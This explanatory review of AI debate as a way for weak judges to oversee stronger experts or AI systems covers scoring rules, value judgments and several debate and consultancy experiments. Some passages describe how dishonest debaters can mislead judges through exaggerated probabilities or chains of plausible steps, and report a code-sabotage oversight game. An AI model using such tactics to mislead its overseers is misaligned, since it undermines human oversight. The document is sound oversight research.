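If a doctor gives a 70% chance that a nerve won't recover, and it does, the estimate may still have been right. A rule that rewards the debater whose estimate was closer to the outcome would encourage exaggeration. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If 98% is accurate, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time under this rule.

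They therefore use a proper scoring rule, a way of awarding points under which people do best on average by stating the probability they believe. One such rule gives a debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If someone believes p and states q, they expect to score

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p. Suppose the two debaters state these probabilities for 100 claims, of which 98 turn out to be true. Each true claim counts in favour of the dishonest debater by a factor of only 1.02, but each false one counts against him by a factor of 200. Overall, the evidence favours the honest debater by more than 5,000 to 1.

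Debaters also need to be able to say that claims are connected. Suppose the surgeon's case depends on two claims, that the weakness began last week and that the muscle has already wasted. The second doctor knows that wasting takes longer than a week, but not which claim is false. If he gives each a 50% chance of being true, the patient may think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano's rules let him say that the first has a 50% chance and that the second has no chance if the first is true.

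Scoring requires somebody to decide what happened. If the score depends on the judge's opinion, the rule rewards debaters for predicting her opinion. When judges accept a certain kind of claim 90% of the time but such claims are true only 60% of the time, the highest-scoring answer is 90%. If the score depends on the outcome, the patient learns it only after she has chosen, and she learns little from one outcome.

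Irving and colleagues point out another problem, with forecasts that describe a chain of events. If each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can tell a story in which every step is plausible but the ending is very unlikely. If a surgeon describes six steps by which the nerve could fail, and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only a 12% chance of happening. A rival surgeon can't point to an implausible step. The rival could tell an equally plausible story with a better ending, but a dishonest rival could do the same against a sound forecast. If the debaters know the probabilities, the doubly-efficient protocol avoids this problem by having them choose the random numbers together.

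### Values inside factual claims

"You need the operation" combines a prediction with a judgment about which mistake would be worse. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so accepting a claim means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision can reasonably depend on what happens if the claim is false. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

Suppose both doctors think there is a 70% chance that the nerve won't recover by itself. If missing a necessary operation is three times as bad as having a needless one, it makes sense to operate whenever this chance is above 25%. If a needless operation is three times as bad, it makes sense only above 75%. So the doctors could agree about every fact and still give opposite advice because they weigh the two mistakes differently. To settle a debate between them, the patient would have to judge how bad each mistake is.

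Even if experts report the probability and let the patient do the weighing, similar choices may already have affected the probability. Suppose the 70% comes from 100 earlier patients who had no operation. Sixty clearly did not recover, twenty clearly did, and the doctors could not tell with the other twenty. The figure is 80% if they count all the unclear cases as failures and 60% if they count them as recoveries. For a patient whose threshold is 75%, this choice determines whether she has the operation. A rival expert can point out this choice, and the patient can then ask for both figures.

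### Domains where only experts recognise experts

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes fields in which novices have much less evidence for judging experts. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, he calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed, as they can when a mechanic fixes a car, and "subtle" if they can't. He says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can still trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work.

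A cognitive island is a field that is subtle and has no such link. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely candidates, though he does not try to prove it. Surgery is not an island, because people can see whether earlier patients walk again. But the question of whether it is wrong to operate on a frightened woman may belong to an island. If so, a debate about it could not end in a step that she can check without moral judgment, which is the ability in question.

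The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that nobody can use moral experts, because anyone able to recognise one does not need one. Nguyen replies that most people are partly competent. Someone may know that he misjudges one kind of question and ask a friend who has judged well on other kinds. Or an adviser may keep raising arguments that are new to him and that he finds better than his own, which gives him reason to think the adviser is the better judge. A debate could help a person with mostly sound judgment in the same way.

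It could make things worse for a person whose judgment is mostly bad. People on an island choose advisers by their own standards, and the advisers then confirm those standards. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious. His examples include racists who choose more fanatical racists as advisers. If such a person judged a debate, both debaters would have an incentive to appeal to the judge's prejudice.

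People who disagree about morality also can't settle their dispute by turning to an expert they both accept. Sarah McGrath, another philosopher, points out that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam to show whose moral judgment is good. Nguyen thinks this problem can't be overcome on an island. Two judges with opposed outlooks could follow the same debate carefully and reach opposite verdicts. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post similarly doubts that people with different worldviews could compare arguments step by step, because each side can use its other beliefs to explain away any objection.

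People might try to avoid choosing whom to trust by listening to everyone. Nguyen reports that Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models and found that true beliefs spread only when people's confidence matched their reliability. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs prevailed.

This argument is weaker if the dispute is partly factual. The doctors might disagree about whether to operate on a frightened woman because only one of them expects her to regret the operation. Records of earlier patients could help settle that factual question.

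### Tasks that stay fuzzy when split

Debate is supposed to make a hard question easier by splitting it into small ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is enough when the small questions also call for judgment. Irving, who proposed debate, is a co-author. The paper is about plans to have AI systems do the research needed to make later AI systems safe, but its argument also applies to human experts.

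Tasks can be crisp, with clear criteria and reliable agreement among experts, or fuzzy, with no clear criteria and room for reasonable experts to disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't say exactly how. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

Researchers may have to decide how much an experiment on one AI system shows about another. They can split this question into parts, but some of the parts will also be questions about relevance. The claim that early surgery gives better results also splits into smaller questions, such as whether the patients in a study were similar enough to the patient being treated and whether six months of follow-up was long enough. Specialists disagree about these too. Bowkis and colleagues say existing protocols assume that one person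 can judge each part clearly and correctly. If specialists disagree about a part, the result may depend on which specialist the judge consults.

The doubly-efficient protocol can represent a 70 to 30 split among specialists as a 70% probability. That is the chance that a randomly chosen specialist will give the majority answer, not the chance that the answer is true. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely and wrongly accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to argue that bad collective judgment can be corrected if a field can keep testing its ideas, but a patient who has to decide within a few weeks can't wait for that.

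Combining the parts is also difficult, because they may be wrong for the same reason. Ten studies of early surgery that all measured recovery in the same misleading way provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing protocols do not handle such shared mistakes satisfactorily, and prover-estimator debate can consider them only for a few parts at a time.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. Whether people can do this for the research they have in mind is an open question. To find out, they suggest using tasks that experts find easy to judge and laypeople find hard, because the experts' verdicts can then serve as the right answers. They can't serve this purpose when the experts disagree.

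## Experiments with non-expert judges

Researchers have tested debate on questions whose answers they already know. The judges are people or AI systems that know less than the debaters, and the researchers count how often the judges pick the right answer. These experiments test two of the model's three idealizations, that the honest expert always plays well and that the judge makes no mistakes. They can't test the third, that the claim has a definite truth value, because scoring the judge requires a settled answer.

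### A hidden text

The early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a long text, and the judge, who could not read it in full, had to answer a question about it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer. But in the 2023 experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debaters could show the judge short quotations from the text, and people picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a "consultancy".

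In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time. The judge knows that the answer may be wrong and can question the adviser, but hears no opposing expert. Most later studies use consultancy as a comparison because it shows what a second expert adds.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems. People who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

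These judges lacked a text. If a debater quotes the sentence "the captain burned the letter", the judge understands it as well as the debater does, so in Goldman's terms the statement becomes exoteric as soon as the judge sees it. A patient looking at her own scan, by contrast, can't see what the surgeon sees because she lacks his training. Hiding a text therefore makes the second idealization nearly true by design.

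According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that the debaters had mostly been finding evidence for the judge. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, and found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

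### People who start with an opinion

Two recent experiments used human judges and asked them for an answer both before and after they heard the arguments.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims from a set of 121, which experts had checked against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of the AI system GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, using sources that the judges did not have. The judges could ask questions. The study ran 448 sessions with debates and 448 with a single adviser. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

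Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, images of black holes and mirror-image molecules. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, whose only advantage over the judges was what they had learned in training. The study had 507 participants, and each took part once, in one of five versions of the experiment. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who heard one adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

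The debate group happened to start with lower accuracy, so it had more mistakes to correct. Among the final answers, 53 of 92 were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after hearing one adviser. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The debate group's final accuracy was also not reliably better than tossing a coin.

The published percentages also let us work out who changed their minds.

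| Experiment and method | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Covid-19, one adviser | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Discoveries, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Discoveries, one adviser | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both experiments, judges corrected their mistakes about as often with a single adviser as with a debate, but far fewer gave up a right answer after a debate. The theory would predict this, since only the judge can object when an adviser defends a false claim alone.

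The judges' earlier beliefs mattered much more in Carro and colleagues' experiment than in the Covid-19 one. People with sceptical views about Covid-19 were right 62.0% of the time before a debate and 69.0% after it, close to the figures for people with mainstream views. They could infer little about the particular claims from their general outlook. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, wrote their false statements to fit a false general belief, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who held such a belief were right 20% of the time before a debate and 44% after it.

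One of these debates was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One side said the United States had held back an existing market by banning them. The other said it had paid for research and then given up because such flights were not viable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The second answered that nobody had developed an aircraft that could reliably fly at supersonic speeds. The rules forbade participants to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had only one debater's word against the other's.

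Unlike the physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, neither experiment made the debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim. The judge decided the whole question after three rounds. The results therefore measure judges' overall impressions, which are closer to what Goldman's novice relies on than to the last step of a debate game. They show that people's overall verdicts are often wrong, but not how often people would misjudge a single step.

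People also gained confidence whether or not they had learned anything. In the second experiment, hearing one adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but did not improve accuracy. Rahman and colleagues scored confidence by its squared error, where lower is better, and found a score of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after one adviser. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing one adviser.

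Judges' confidence was a better indicator of their accuracy after a debate. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with about 61% for all judges, though only about a quarter were that confident. When small groups of judges then discussed the debate, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their confidence rose again.

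### What a lone adviser's word is worth

The comparison with consultancy can make a single expert look worse than he is, because the consultant's answer is chosen at random and a real surgeon does not choose recommendations that way.

In the Covid-19 experiment, the single adviser argued for the truth in 218 sessions and against it in 230. Judges sided with him 84% of the time when he was right and 63% of the time when he was wrong. So if an adviser convinced a judge, the odds that his claim was true rose by a factor of only 1.3.

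If the adviser were right 90% of the time and people responded to him as before, they would reach the right answer 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. With these response rates, one adviser does better than a debate once he is right more than about 70% of the time. If people simply believed the adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would also be right 90% of the time.

This calculation assumes the adviser is honest, so it does not make consultancy a bad test. Consultancy shows how well a novice copes with an expert whose claims carry no information, so it is a fair test of soundness. It does not show whether a typical patient would gain from a second doctor who disagrees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore uses "open consultancy", in which the adviser argues for the answer he worked out himself.

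### When a critic helps an AI judge

In that paper, a stronger AI system proposes an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker AI system sees the question, the answer and the arguments, with nothing hidden from it, and judges whether the answer is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids.

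The paper scores judges by "macro-F1", which averages how well they recognise right answers and how well they recognise wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything gets a low score. Compared with open consultancy, a debate with the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of systems and made no measurable difference in the other two. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

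| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, one adviser | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

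In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and tended to summarise what each side had said.

This experiment comes closest to examining the first two idealizations separately. The critics were not perfect players. Most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong answers, which means they missed a flaw, the failure that worried Barnes and Christiano. The weaker judges failed to check a claim they had been shown. But both failures occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which was responsible for the poor results, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

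A patient can fail in the same way as the weaker judges. If her second doctor says a measurement is wrong and she concludes only that the doctors disagree, she has gained nothing from him and has to read the two reports herself.

Carro and colleagues also used AI judges, with mixed results. When the judges had no instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the facts were probably in these judges' training data. A judge that is already right 85% of the time can lose much more accuracy from persuasive wrong arguments than it can gain from right ones.

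### Wider gaps in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as AI judges fall further behind the systems they oversee. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent has 10-to-1 odds of winning. Each AI system had one rating for general ability, one for debating and one for judging. On a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, judging skill rose with general ability, but debating skill stayed flat because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent.

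Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseer starts 400 points below the system it oversees. The estimate allows for intermediate steps, in which the overseer first checks a slightly stronger system, which then checks a stronger one. Debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, and a game about finding sabotage in computer code 10.0% of the time. Debate had the highest rate of the four games they studied, but they point out that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. As the gap grows, the estimated success rate in debate falls towards 50%.

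These figures come from lines fitted to the ratings, not from counting the results of debates across a 400-point gap. They also don't separate the first two idealizations, because a low score may mean that the honest debater argued badly or that the judge misunderstood a good argument.

A weak judge can also do worse than chance. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 multiple-choice questions, most at graduate level, on which two strong AI systems disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker AI systems. On the hardest set, with 80 or 88 questions for each pair of experts, the judges were right between 33% and 44% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for picking one of the experts' two answers at random.

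In these debates, each debater defended the answer it had reached by itself rather than an assigned side, so a debater who was wrong was mistaken, not lying. Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie does not cover an opponent who believes what he says. But when a patient's two doctors disagree, it is more likely that both believe what they say than that one is lying.

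### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a method that lets either expert system adopt the other's answer. After each exchange, the two systems look for the "crux", the point on which their disagreement depends, and each may keep its answer or switch. The judge then sees the whole conversation.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
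| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each expert's arguments, written separately | 57.0% |
| The experts' attempt to agree | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the stronger expert's own answers | 64.6% |

The collaborative method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. But with a stronger judge, debate did about three points better.

The judge contributed almost nothing to the collaborative result. The experts ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of the 607 cases Jiang and colleagues report. Accuracy therefore depends on whether the experts settle on the right answer, so the second idealization remains untested.

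The first idealization did badly. When GPT-4o had the right answer before an exchange, it switched to the wrong one 86% of the time. It gave up wrong answers at almost the same rate, so a switch indicated almost nothing about whether its first answer was right. Kimi K2's switches were more informative, since it gave up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are broadly honest, and concede that neither method protects a judge against a dishonest one. The collaborative method may be more vulnerable, because a dishonest expert can refuse to give way until a polite colleague concedes. Simply following the stronger of the two experts, who was right 64.6% of the time, also did slightly better on average, so a judge who knew which expert had the better track record could have ignored the conversation. This supports Goldman's view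 of track records.

### Where the findings conflict

The studies reached different results on whether people or AI systems make better judges. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o did as well as people after a debate (69.8% and 70.1%), and better (78.5%) when told to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges general beliefs in a similar way and found that their accuracy was close to people's. The two studies used different questions, and the AI judges may have already known many of the answers. Questions about events after a model's training would remove this advantage. The human results are more relevant to how well laypeople judge, but they come from only two recent experiments.

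The studies also raise doubts about whether replies help, although in theory each reply narrows the dispute. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's first objection, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the experiment with strong AI systems that disagreed, separate arguments helped weak judges more than a debate did. Replies may be useless in practice, or a few rounds of free argument followed by a verdict on the whole question may be a poor imitation of the game in the theorem.

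Final accuracy doesn't show whether errors come from the expert or the judge. If the honest expert finds the flaw in a false argument 80% of the time, and the judge then recognises it as a flaw 85% of the time, they reject the argument 68% of the time. An expert who succeeds 95% of the time with a judge who succeeds 72% of the time gives about the same figure. The first pair needs a better expert, while the second needs smaller or clearer steps.

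An experiment could measure the two rates separately:

1. Experts write arguments in numbered steps on questions with settled answers that laypeople can't work out.
2. The researchers make one step false in half of the arguments.
3. A rival expert, who knows only that there may be a mistake, names the step he thinks is wrong, or none.
4. One group of laypeople judges only the named step, and a second group does so after the experts have argued about it.
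5. Other groups judge the whole question after hearing a free debate, two separate advisers, or one adviser who argues for what he believes.

The third step measures how often experts find the flaw, and the fourth measures how often novices recognise it. Comparing the two groups in the fourth step would show whether replies help once the dispute is narrow. The fifth step would show whether narrowing the dispute was worth the effort, and would treat the single expert fairly.

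Such an experiment would need to be larger than the existing ones. Researchers need about 360 people for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Carro and colleagues had 92 for the debate and 80 for the single adviser. The Covid-19 experiment had 448 sessions for each method, but the same 68 people judged all of them, so a few unusually good or bad judges could have affected many results.
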